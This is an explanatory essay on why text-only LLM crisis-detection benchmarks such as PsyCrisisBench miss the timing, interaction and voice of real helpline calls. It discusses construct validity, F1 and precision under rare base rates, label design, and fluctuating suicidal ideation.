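# Why text-only crisis benchmarks miss the timing, interaction and voice of real helpline conversations

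## Helplines, crisis benchmarks and what it means for a test to be valid

A helpline connects people in distress with a trained counsellor or volunteer by phone, text message or web chat. The national helpline in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described it in 2026 as a network of independent centres that answer calls, texts and chats from people in suicidal crisis or emotional distress.

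In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a widening gap between demand for helplines and the supply of trained staff. They suggest that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might help. Many people in distress already talk to chatbots directly. Researchers test the models with crisis benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring how well a model detects or responds to a mental-health crisis. In many benchmarks, each item is a piece of text that the model has to sort into a category, for example by whether the writer shows suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan). A helpline conversation, however, unfolds over time as two people respond to each other, often aloud. It is an open question how much a model's score on the sorting task shows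 about how it would do in such a conversation.

### One contact from opening to close

Suppose a woman calls 988 because her marriage has ended. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a supplemental guide for the network's centres, divides the conversation into three phases.

The first phase is about connection and immediate safety. The counsellor lets the caller say why she called and then, whatever the reason, asks about suicide. The counsellor must ask, in whatever words they choose, whether she has thought of suicide today or in the last few days, and whether she has already done anything today to harm herself. The guide recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat or text exchange, because an attempt already under way must be dealt with first. The first question includes the last few days because someone who is not ready to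 talk about tonight may be willing to talk about last week, and that can build enough trust for her to say how she is now.

If she says she has had thoughts of suicide, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires a safety assessment that covers her desire to die, her intent, her capability to act on it, and the "buffers" that protect her. The assessment is part of the second phase, in which the counsellor listens to her story, clarifies what is missing and works out a plan with her.

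If the counsellor believes a caller is likely to seriously harm or kill herself in the very near future unless someone acts, the caller is at imminent risk. De-escalation then takes priority. The counsellor tries to involve her in securing her own safety and looks for the least invasive way to do it. Sending emergency services without her consent is a last resort, used when she cannot or will not take part or when an attempt is in progress. A supervisor must afterwards review every case in which a centre asked for emergency services.

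The two of them make the safety plan together, ideally in writing. It lists her warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals she can turn to, and steps to make her surroundings safer. In the third phase the counsellor wraps up and offers follow-up. According to Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), the first follow-up typically takes place 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, or sooner if safety requires it. Centres should offer a follow-up by phone to people who came by chat or text, if they agree, although some will prefer to keep writing.

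These are one network's rules, and real contacts run less neatly. Some callers are not at risk themselves but are worried about somebody else.

### What a benchmark score is made of

Claims that one model is "better" than another generally rest on benchmarks, according to *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a predictive benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. For a crisis benchmark, the problem might be "does this caller express suicidal ideation?" and the dataset might be a few hundred transcripts, each labelled by a trained person.

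The obvious metric would be accuracy, the share of right answers. It works badly when crises are rare. Imagine 1,000 conversations, of which 100 contain suicidal ideation. A program that never raises an alarm is right 900 times and helps nobody. Researchers therefore report precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of true cases that the model finds) and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

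F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by raising an alarm at everything or at almost nothing. With invented counts for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation present, alarm raised | 80 | 60 |
| Ideation present, no alarm | 20 | 40 |
| Ideation absent, alarm raised | 40 | 5 |
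| Ideation absent, no alarm | 860 | 895 |
| Precision | 80/120 = 0.67 | 60/65 = 0.92 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The F1 scores are equal, yet model B misses twice as many people. Deng and colleagues chose F1 because both kinds of error have serious consequences at a helpline. A miss leaves a person at high risk without help, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. That is a fair reason to report both errors, but not to treat them as equally bad. A helpline that is more concerned about misses should look at recall separately.

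F1 also depends on how common crises are in the test set. If model A is tested on 1,000 conversations, half of which contain suicidal ideation, and it still catches 80% of true cases and raises false alarms on about 4% of the rest, its precision rises to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.87, even though the model has not improved.

### Construct validity and its two faults

A helpline manager who reads "F1 = 0.87" wants to know whether the model is good at recognising a crisis. Measurement researchers call a quality like this a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts height, which anyone can measure directly, with a model's capability, which researchers can only infer from its answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the quality the test is supposed to measure.

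In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the classic modern statement on the subject, Samuel Messick wrote that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning people give the scores and the actions they base on them. Judging whether a crisis benchmark is valid therefore requires knowing what its score is for.

Messick named two ways a test can go wrong, and thought both were present in every assessment. Construct under-representation means the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in a car park would have this fault. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores rise or fall with something other than that quality. Messick's own example is a test of subject knowledge with reading passages so hard that poor readers fail whatever they know. This fault can also inflate scores, as when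 examinees already know the passage.

The second fault is easy to see in some crisis benchmarks. Deng and colleagues told models to answer in JSON, a rigid format for structured data, and marked an answer wrong if it broke the format, even when its content was correct. A low score may therefore partly reflect trouble with formatting. Conversely, a model has an advantage if its training data included the test items.

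Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is often arguable. For example, transcripts produced by speech recognition software usually contain errors. Coping with these errors is part of the job if a helpline plans to feed such transcripts to a model, but if the claim is about clinical judgement, the errors are irrelevant and lower the score.

The evidence that LLM benchmarks are valid is generally rather thin. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so its figures don't cover tests of spoken conversation.

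Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. Messick discussed a related idea, ecological sampling, in which test makers choose tasks by their importance in the real work, based on what people in the job do and what distinguishes the experts. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues warn that high scores on exam-style medical questions do not predict how models perform in open-ended clinical scenarios, where communication and understanding of context matter as much as factual recall. This warning applies only partly to helpline transcripts, which are closer to practice than exam questions are. But even a benchmark taken word for word from real calls can create unrealistic conditions by presenting each call as a complete, silent transcript, whereas a counsellor hears the caller and must respond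 without knowing how the call will end.

### Two uses of a model

The woman who rang 988 might encounter a language model in either of two roles. In one, she talks to a human counsellor while the model estimates her risk from the conversation, either during the call or afterwards. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes its system this way, as decision support for triage and resource planning under human oversight. In the other, she talks to the model instead of a counsellor, and the model has to do whatever the counsellor would have done.

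A test can be valid for one use but not for another. PsyCrisisBench, which Deng and colleagues built, gives models transcripts of human helpline calls to label. This is close to what a helpline needs from software that flags finished calls for a supervisor, so a high F1 is decent evidence that the software will work, as long as the test calls resemble the helpline's own. For a chatbot that talks to callers, the same F1 leaves most of what it must do untested. The transcript may contain the caller's disclosure only because a trained counsellor asked for it. A chatbot would have to think to ask, find the right moment, and respond to the answer.

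Tests of models as conversation partners therefore score more than whether the model detects risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) uses five criteria: whether the chatbot detects risk, asks directly about it, takes appropriate action, validates the person's feelings and works with them, and keeps safe boundaries. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 configurations of 33 models through conversations with simulated patients, which are language models playing a person in distress. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker. The mean score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, on which individual configurations ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The clinical judgement score alone would have shown almost no difference between the configurations.

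*DistressBench* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote its 718 conversations and the criteria for each. Across the 25 models tested, when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one specified action, such as naming the particular crisis service the situation called for, 35.3% of the time. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to help, and there is only weak evidence that the score tracks clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply was adequate, so 35.3% is not a rate of dangerous replies. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) measures the two abilities separately, testing three models on detection and five on the quality of their responses.

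Noticing a crisis during one's own conversation is a slightly different task from labelling someone else's transcript. These results are good evidence that recognising a crisis and responding well to it are different skills, but they do not measure how well an F1 score on transcripts predicts either one.

### The argument in premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge to describe how a test score supports a conclusion. The bridge has several spans, and the inference fails if any one of them does. The first span runs from the test calls to other calls of the same kind, the second to related tests and data, the third to the task itself, and the last to a decision such as deploying the model. The case against text-only crisis benchmarks mostly leaves open that the first span may hold. It is directed at the other spans and has three premises.

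1. A crisis conversation has structure in time, in interaction and in voice.
2. Static text classification removes that structure. (A static test fixes its input in advance, so the model's reply cannot change what comes next.)
3. What the test removes changes the conclusions that people draw from its scores.

Helpline practice gives the first premise some support. The 988 rules set an order and rough timing for the questions, and the counsellor's next steps depend on the answers. Vowels and colleagues add that risk may emerge gradually, through talk of hopelessness or isolation, and that mild distress may become acute before the conversation ends. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* adds descriptions of paralinguistic cues to the transcript because ordinary transcripts lose them. These cues are what a voice conveys besides words, such as pitch, loudness, pace, pauses,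 sighs and crying. This evidence shows that counsellors and researchers think the structure matters, but not how much it matters.

Anyone can check the second premise by looking at how a test works, and it holds more for some tests than for others. A full transcript preserves the order of turns and the counsellor's side of the conversation, even if one label for the whole call gives the model little reason to use them. A single message out of context preserves neither. Transcripts and single messages both leave out how the voice sounded unless someone describes it in the text.

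The third premise needs the most evidence, because the first two could be true and harmless. A caller whose voice is breaking may also say plainly that she wants to die, so the text would already contain what the recording would have added. Or the loss might lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that something like this happened in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet benchmark with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. A stable ranking would be enough for a helpline choosing between two models, but not for one that needs to know how many callers a model will miss.

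The most direct evidence for the third premise would therefore come from testing the same models with and without the timing, the other speaker or the voice, and checking whether the score, the ranking or the decision to use a model changes. A result for software that labels finished calls may not hold for a chatbot that takes part in them.

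## How a helpline call becomes a text test item

PsyCrisisBench is closer to a helpline's work than most crisis benchmarks because every item in it began as a real call. The calls came from the Hangzhou Psychological Assistance Hotline, a free, 24-hour service that a mental health hospital in eastern China runs for callers nationwide. Its operators train in suicide risk assessment before they take calls, and the hotline tells callers in a voice message that it will record the conversation and document it anonymously for research. Turning a call into a test item takes several steps, and each removes something the operator had.

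### Choosing 540 calls out of 21,527

Deng and colleagues started with 21,527 calls from 2023. They dropped silent calls, harassment calls, calls shorter than 60 seconds and calls from people who only wanted information. They kept only the first call from each person.

These exclusions are sensible for a text benchmark, since a silent call has no words to label. But an operator who picks up and hears nothing still has to decide how long to stay on the line and what to say. A caller who hangs up after 40 seconds may have lost their nerve. Keeping only first calls also leaves out repeat calls, in which an operator can sometimes tell that a caller they know sounds worse than last week.

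The researchers then took 270 high-risk calls and matched them with 270 others by time of call, type of call, and the caller's gender and marital status. Matching is good practice because it stops a model from scoring well by, for example, treating every late-night call as dangerous. But the 270 high-risk calls make up half the test set and only about one in 80 of the 21,527 calls, which inflates a model's precision. All 540 calls come from one Mandarin-speaking hotline in one year, so Deng and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other languages, populations or services.

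### Turning speech into text

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribed the recordings. Calls averaged 33 minutes and 6,489 words, though in Chinese a "word" may mean a single character. The researchers arranged the text into turns and checked every transcript by hand to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details.

Transcription keeps the order of the turns but loses tone, pace and hesitation. Deng and colleagues think this loss probably limits how well either people or models can do on the test. Speech recognition errors add noise. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript contains many mistakes, with instructions to ignore nonsensical phrases and work out the meaning from context, so a score partly measures how well a model repairs bad transcripts.

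Removing addresses protects callers, and using the data would be hard to justify otherwise. But an operator who has to send help needs an address, and the test has no equivalent of getting one from a caller who may not want to give it.

### Four labels from one questionnaire

The labels come from the hotline's records of a 20-item questionnaire on depression and suicide risk, which the operator completed for each call. The researchers turned the answers into four yes-or-no labels: depressed mood, suicidal ideation, suicide plan and high risk.

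The ideation label depends on one item, which in the English version is whether the caller has *ever* thought about harming themselves. This is broader than what clinicians usually mean by suicidal ideation, because it has no time limit and could include self-injury without any wish to die. The 988 counsellor in the earlier example asks about today and the last few days. The models are given only the words "suicidal ideation" and must answer yes or no, so a model could reasonably answer no about a caller who hurt herself ten years ago and be marked wrong.

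One label also covers the whole call, so a "yes" does not show whether the caller spoke of suicide in the second minute or the thirtieth, or whether she felt better or worse by the end. Deng and colleagues concede that yes-or-no labels compress states that are continuous and changing.

The risk label follows from the other answers by a rule:

high risk = ideation AND (a specific plan OR enough risk-factor points)

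Callers receive points for a past suicide attempt, for suicide or self-injury among people close to them, for little hope about the future, for a recent serious illness, major life event or substance abuse, and for moderate or severe depression. A caller who reports suicidal ideation also cannot be given the mood label "normal".

So the four tasks are not independent, and the label counts show how closely two of them overlap. Of the 540 callers, 305 reported ideation and 270 were at high risk. Since nobody can be at high risk without ideation, only 35 callers had ideation without being at high risk. Suppose a program somehow knew the correct ideation label for each call and copied it into the space for risk. It would find all 270 high-risk callers and raise 35 false alarms:

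precision = 270/305 = 0.89, recall = 270/270 = 1, F1 = 0.94

That beats every model, and the human operators, on risk. No real program has the correct ideation labels in advance, but the calculation shows how little the risk task adds to the ideation task. A helpline that wants triage software needs to know whether the software can distinguish, among callers who have thought about suicide, those who are in danger from those who are not. PsyCrisisBench provides little evidence about this because it has only 35 callers in the second group.

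### One prompt, one answer

The model receives the whole transcript and instructions and returns all four answers together, so it can use the end of the call to interpret the beginning. It never has to decide whether to ask a question, wait or call a supervisor. Deng and colleagues describe their evaluation as static and single-turn, and say it therefore misses the conversational strategies central to crisis work. They also name the strict JSON format as a limitation. Several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, scored below chance mainly because they failed to follow it.

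Another problem is that the prompt defines high risk differently from the questionnaire rule. Under the prompt's definition, a call is high-risk if the caller is in an immediate, severe crisis and needs urgent intervention, and non-high-risk if talking can relieve her distress or the operator can refer her to longer-term help. A caller who describes a specific plan, then grows calmer and agrees to see a doctor, would probably not count as high-risk under this definition, but she would under the rule. A model that follows its instructions may therefore get this call wrong.

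Deng and colleagues also gave some models four example calls from the hotline's 2022 records, with the correct answers. All four labels were positive in two of the examples and negative in the other two, so the models may have learned that the labels go together. Of the 38 models tested with and without the examples, 19 did significantly better on risk with them.

### What "comparable to operators" means

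Deng and colleagues tested 64 models. The table gives the models' best F1 score on each of three tasks, with 95% confidence intervals, beside the scores of two trained hotline operators. The models did worst on the fourth task, mood. The last column, calculated from the label counts, gives the score a program would get by answering "yes" to every call.

| Task | Best model | Operators reading transcripts | Always "yes" |
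|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 0.880 (0.865–0.895) | 0.910 (0.886–0.932) | 0.72 |
| Suicide plan | 0.779 (0.756–0.802) | 0.772 (0.725–0.815) | 0.53 |
| High risk | 0.907 (0.891–0.921) | 0.897 (0.870–0.923) | 0.67 |

The last column is a reason not to compare scores across tasks. The score of 0.779 on plans is lower than the 0.880 on ideation, but it is further above what a program would get by always answering "yes", because fewer callers had a plan.

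The best models and the operators perform similarly on all three tasks. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models are "broadly comparable to trained human operators in text-based crisis assessment". The qualifier "text-based" is important because the two operators worked only from transcripts, so they couldn't hear the caller or ask her anything. On a live call, an operator who is unsure whether someone has a plan can ask.

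Operators also don't normally do this kind of work. Each read 270 transcripts, about 1.75 million words at the average length, or nearly 150 hours of conversation. Deng and colleagues suggest that operators, who have no special training in judging calls from text, may miss details when reading at length. This is plausible, and would mean the human scores understate how well the same people could do on the phone.

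The human scores measure how well two readers could recover from a transcript what a colleague had recorded after a live conversation. The "correct" answers came from the operators who had taken the calls, heard the callers and chosen the questions. The readers' disagreement with these labels reflects what the transcripts left out, the readers' own mistakes and any errors in the original forms, and the study cannot separate these. If Deng and colleagues had asked other operators to listen to the recordings, the difference between listeners and readers would have shown roughly how much the voice matters to people.

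In a study of 1,057 calls to the same hotline, Rao and co-workers found that acoustic features had negligible predictive value compared with the meaning of the text. This is some evidence that the voice adds little for software, but an experienced operator may hear more than the features a computer extracts from a recording.

The table makes the models look slightly stronger than they are, for two reasons. It reports the best result on each task from 64 models, 38 of them tested in two ways, and the top score among so many is usually partly luck. A different model also did best on each task, while a helpline would probably install only one. The second effect is small, since QwQ-32B, which anyone can download, scored 0.869 on ideation, 0.773 on plans and 0.907 on risk.

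The models' confidence intervals are also too narrow. Each model labelled the same 540 calls three times, and the researchers pooled the answers and resampled them as if they were 1,620 separate cases. But three answers about one call provide little more information than one. If a model usually gives the same answer each time, the true interval is wider by a factor of nearly √3, or about 1.7. The table supports this, since the operators' interval on risk is about 1.8 times as wide as the best model's, although both are based on the same calls. Wider intervals would give even less reason to conclude that either the operators or the models did better.

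For software that will only ever read finished transcripts, people reading the same transcripts are still a fair comparison.

### Does the transcript contain its own answer?

A transcript of a helpline call may include the operator's question about suicide and the caller's answer. If the label simply records that answer, a model only has to find the question and read the reply, without judging anything.

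Chinese hotlines sometimes work this way. *Comparisons of Characteristics Between Psychological Support Hotline Callers* describes operators who ask each caller whether, in the last two weeks, they have often thought of death or of harming themselves, or have felt they would be better off dead. If the caller says yes, the operator asks about a plan, and then classifies the caller from the replies. In *Suicide attempt risks among hotline callers*, operators assessed callers at the beginning of the call.

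It is less clear when operators in Hangzhou assessed callers. Deng and colleagues write in one place that operators assess callers during the consultation and complete the labels afterwards, and in another that they do the assessment immediately after the call. Most likely, operators ask the questions during the call and fill in the form afterwards. One item is a rating of hope from 0 to 100, which an operator could hardly supply without asking the caller.

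Several results fit the idea that the transcript text contains much of the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 0.893 on ideation after training on 520 of the hotline's calls from 2022, higher than the best of the 64 models without such training. It may have learned how this hotline asks its questions and fills in its forms, since it seems unlikely that 520 calls gave it better clinical judgement than the largest commercial systems. The best models that reason at length before answering did no better than the best models that answer directly, and Deng and colleagues suggest that direct pattern matching may be enough for the tasks other than mood. Machine translation into English also made little difference. Without examples, QwQ-32B's score went from 0.837 to 0.851 on ideation and from 0.874 to 0.858 on risk, so the test probably depends more on what callers said than on their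 exact wording.

But the transcripts don't always make the answer clear. If each one contained a clear question and a clear reply, trained operators should have scored close to 1 on both measures, but they scored 0.910 on ideation and 0.772 on plans. Both questions are on the same form, so the form's prompt to ask can't alone explain why plans were so much harder. Perhaps operators asked about plans less directly, callers gave vaguer replies, or the software garbled some of the replies.

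Researchers with access to the transcripts could count how many contain the questionnaire's wording, delete those questions and the replies, and run the models again. A large fall in F1 would mean that the original score mostly reflected reading comprehension, while a small one would mean that the models can pick up risk from the rest of the conversation.

If the software is meant to flag finished calls for a supervisor, the questions belong in the test, because real calls contain them too.

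### Benchmarks with no helpline in them

Other crisis benchmarks don't start from calls. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and loneliness. Mental health professionals labelled 600 posts for testing. The seven crisis types are active and passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment. Each is also tagged as ongoing or past, which gives more information about time than PsyCrisisBench does. Among 15 models, Claude-4-Sonnet had the highest F1 when every label counted equally (0.852), and GPT-5 had the highest when every category counted equally (0.816).

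A post is one person's account, written without interruption. The annotators avoided assigning a label unless the signs were clear. That is a sound rule for labelling text, but a counsellor who was unsure would ask another question. The annotators also ignored descriptions of other people's crises, whereas helplines regularly hear from worried friends and relatives. The models often confused passive ideation (a wish to be dead) with active ideation (an intention to act), which a single follow-up question might distinguish.

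The labelling process may have favoured some of the models. After people labelled the 600 test posts, a psychologist reviewed 131 of them because the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. Reviewing doubtful labels is worthwhile, but choosing them this way can correct human errors that lowered those models' scores while missing errors that the humans and models both made.

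*Between Help and Harm* sorts messages into six crisis types: self-harm, suicidal ideation, violent thoughts, anxiety crisis, risk-taking, and substance abuse or withdrawal. The messages come from 12 public datasets that include counselling transcripts, forum posts, conversations between people and AI systems, and synthetic text. The researchers kept only the user's side and merged each multi-turn conversation into a single message, whereas PsyCrisisBench keeps both speakers. If a counsellor asked "Are you thinking about suicide?" and the user wrote "yes, since Sunday", the merged message would contain the reply without the question.

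Four experts labelled 206 of these messages, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. The researchers then used gpt-4o-mini to label the 2,046 test messages, so the test labels come from one model, not from the experts. Its labels had matched the experts' labels better than any other model's did, and slightly better than the experts' labels matched each other.

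In the second half of the study, five models replied to each message without seeing any earlier conversation, and gpt-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). *Between Help and Harm* reports high average scores but also serious failures. Grok-4-fast averaged 4.75, yet 17.5% of its replies to messages about self-harm received the lowest score. The models mostly handled explicit statements of distress adequately. They did worse when a message hinted at risk or only asked for information, and could answer such a message as a neutral query even when able to label it as a crisis.

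The shortest items are in a dataset from Verily, a health technology company. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crises. The messages average about 18 words, compared with about 6,500 for a PsyCrisisBench transcript. Around 91% of the crisis messages state the risk outright. The non-crisis messages are about routine health matters such as appointments, insurance and test results, so a filter rarely has to distinguish someone in danger from someone who is very unhappy but safe.

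Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which messages were crises, with a kappa of 0.99. They had only two categories, which makes agreement easier than in *Between Help and Harm*, but a kappa that high also suggests that few of the messages were ambiguous. Verily's own filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. Nelson and colleagues then tried it on 794 human-written messages from a dataset published by the chip company Nvidia. It still caught 98.2% of the crises, but it wrongly flagged 14.1% of the rest.

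Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their messages are simulated, English-only and single-turn, and expect that performance may drop in longer conversations. Their filter is meant for messages that people type into health software, so short messages are a reasonable place to start. A helpline would learn very little from the 99% figure, because few callers open with a one-line statement of what is wrong, and an operator may spend half an hour finding out.

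## What is lost when a crisis is reduced to a yes-or-no label

A "high risk" label on a test item could refer to the caller's state during the call, a professional's judgement of her, or what she did afterwards. These often agree, but they can differ. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes callers to a Beijing hotline whose operators later ring people back to ask whether they have attempted suicide. One caller, a 13-year-old girl, felt lost and disappointed with life but did not state any intention to kill herself. The operator's questionnaire and a language model both put her at low to moderate risk, and she later attempted suicide. Both put a 32-year-old man who expressed a strong wish to die at high risk, and he made no attempt during the follow-up period.

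The high rating was a false alarm if the label records what the man did later, but it was probably right if the label describes the state he was in. Chen and colleagues seem to hold both views. They count the alarm as an error in their F1 score but call it meaningful because callers like him need close attention.

The operator may also have helped him. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a study of the same hotline, reports that every caller whom operators rated as high-risk received a crisis intervention during the call. When an intervention works, the caller makes no attempt, and software that correctly detected the danger is scored as wrong.

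| The label stands for | Where researchers get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's state | Her answers to questions | She may hide it, and it can change within hours |
| A professional's judgement | A counsellor's form, or experts who read the transcript | Professionals disagree |
| What the caller does later | Follow-up calls or medical records | Help may prevent the act, and some callers cannot be reached |

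PsyCrisisBench's labels mix the first two, since operators recorded what callers told them and a rule then turned the answers into "high risk".

### Suicidal thoughts can change within hours

Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. A phone app prompted them four times a day for 28 days to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves at that moment, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. The researchers repeated the study with 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) from the same person's rating a few hours earlier, and nearly everyone had at least one change that large.

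Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden also rose and fell over a few hours. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were high, but were of limited use in predicting how those thoughts would change next.

*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants answered surveys five times a day and, during some hours, every ten minutes. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's current suicidal intent helped predict their later intent for only two or three hours, while desire was predictive for about 20 hours. A single "suicidal ideation" label usually covers both desire and intent.

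How long periods of severe suicidal desire seem to last depends on how often researchers ask. Widely spaced surveys gave an estimate of 9.5 hours, and surveys ten minutes apart gave 1.4 hours. Of the 31 people who ever rated their intent at 8 or more out of 10, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys. Among participants whose answers varied enough to analyse, Coppersmith and colleagues found that two answers given less than 45 minutes apart differed about a third of the time. The average call in PsyCrisisBench is not much shorter than 45 minutes, so a caller's state could change before the call ends. But a one-point change on the 11-point scale counted as a difference, so many of these changes may have been too small to matter to a counsellor.

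Some people hardly fluctuate, and 15 of the 105 rated their intent as zero every time. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* reports that the average across patients was fairly stable, but individuals differed considerably. Adolescents seem to vary too. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* reports substantial changes between surveys among 51 inpatients in Germany, who answered seven times a day for a week. None of these studies included surveys during a helpline call, when talking to a counsellor might make people's thoughts change faster.

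How much this matters depends on what the label records. PsyCrisisBench's ideation label has no time limit, so a "yes" stays true but gives little information about the caller's state tonight. A label for current intent would be more useful to a counsellor, but it could be out of date by the time a supervisor reads the transcript.

### Fifty years of trying to predict suicide

Researchers could avoid these problems by labelling each call with what the caller did afterwards, but suicidal acts are very hard to predict. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. Few of the studies had examined several risk factors together, so the team called for machine-learning algorithms that could combine them.

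Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity, or recall, was between 45% and 82%. Specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm correctly leaves unflagged, was between 91% and 95%. Estimated precision was 6% to 17%, so most of the people flagged as high risk neither died by suicide nor went to hospital for self-harm during the follow-up. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

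This evidence applies only loosely to helplines. The average study in the 2017 meta-analysis lasted nearly ten years, and according to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, only 1% of the meta-analysis's predictive analyses covered less than 30 days. A counsellor mostly needs to know whether the caller is safe tonight. The failure to predict suicide over several years is weak evidence about whether people or models can recognise immediate danger.

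### Why precision falls when crises are rare

An algorithm can have a specificity above 90% and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because the people without the outcome vastly outnumber the others. The formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × share) / (sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share))

where "share" is the proportion of calls that really are high-risk.

Suppose a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. In a test set like PsyCrisisBench, with 270 high-risk calls and 270 others, it finds 243 of the high-risk calls and raises 27 false alarms, so its precision is 243/270 = 0.90.

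Now suppose a helpline runs the same program on 21,527 calls, of which 270 are high-risk. The program still finds 243 of them, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 21,257 calls, or about 2,126. Its precision is 243/2,369, or about 0.10, and its F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.18.

The share of 270 in 21,527 is only illustrative, because the 270 are the calls Deng and colleagues selected for their test. The hotline's real share of high-risk calls could be much higher. If it were one in ten, precision would be 0.50.

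Spittal and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag people who have the outcome as people who do not. Its precision would be 0.1% for predicting suicide in the general population over a year, but 66% for predicting repeat self-harm among people whom a hospital has just treated for self-harm. They criticise studies that test algorithms on samples in which half the people have the outcome and then report the high precision as if it would hold in practice.

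*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* later reported a combined AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, which looks more favourable but is consistent with the findings of Spittal and colleagues, whose studies had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how rare the outcome is, so a model can rank people fairly well and still raise mostly false alarms.

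### The Beijing hotline's follow-up data

In two studies, researchers tried to predict suicidal acts (suicides and attempts) from recorded calls to the Beijing hotline. Both studies compared software with the hotline's own risk scale, which operators normally fill in during the call. The scale covers 12 elements and totals 0 to 16 points, with 8 or more meaning high risk. A caller with the maximum for suicidal thoughts and plans (4 points), an acute life event (2) and severe depression (1) has 7 points, so she falls in the same category as a caller with 0.

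Song and colleagues started with 8,838 people who called between 2015 and 2017 and whom the hotline followed for 12 months. In that time, 746 of them (8.4%) had a confirmed suicidal act. The researchers combined these 746 with 803 randomly chosen callers who had none. They trained a model on the recordings of most of these 1,549 people and tested it on 310 others from the group, half of whom had a later suicidal act.

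The table gives the results for the scale and for Song and colleagues' model, with a program that flags everyone for comparison. The counts follow from the published percentages, and the last column applies the formula above to the hotline's real rate of 8.4%.

| | Later acts flagged (of 155) | False alarms (of 155) | F1 | Precision at 8.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' scale | 121 | 76 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
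| Speech model | 132 | 84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Flag everyone | 155 | 155 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The model's F1 is 2.4 percentage points higher than the scale's, which Song and colleagues present as a sign of its potential. But it is less than five points higher than the score for flagging everyone, and four of the eight other models they tried scored lower than flagging everyone. At the real rate, about seven in every eight alarms would be false for both the model and the scale. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not match the real proportions, and plan to test the model on new calls as they come in.

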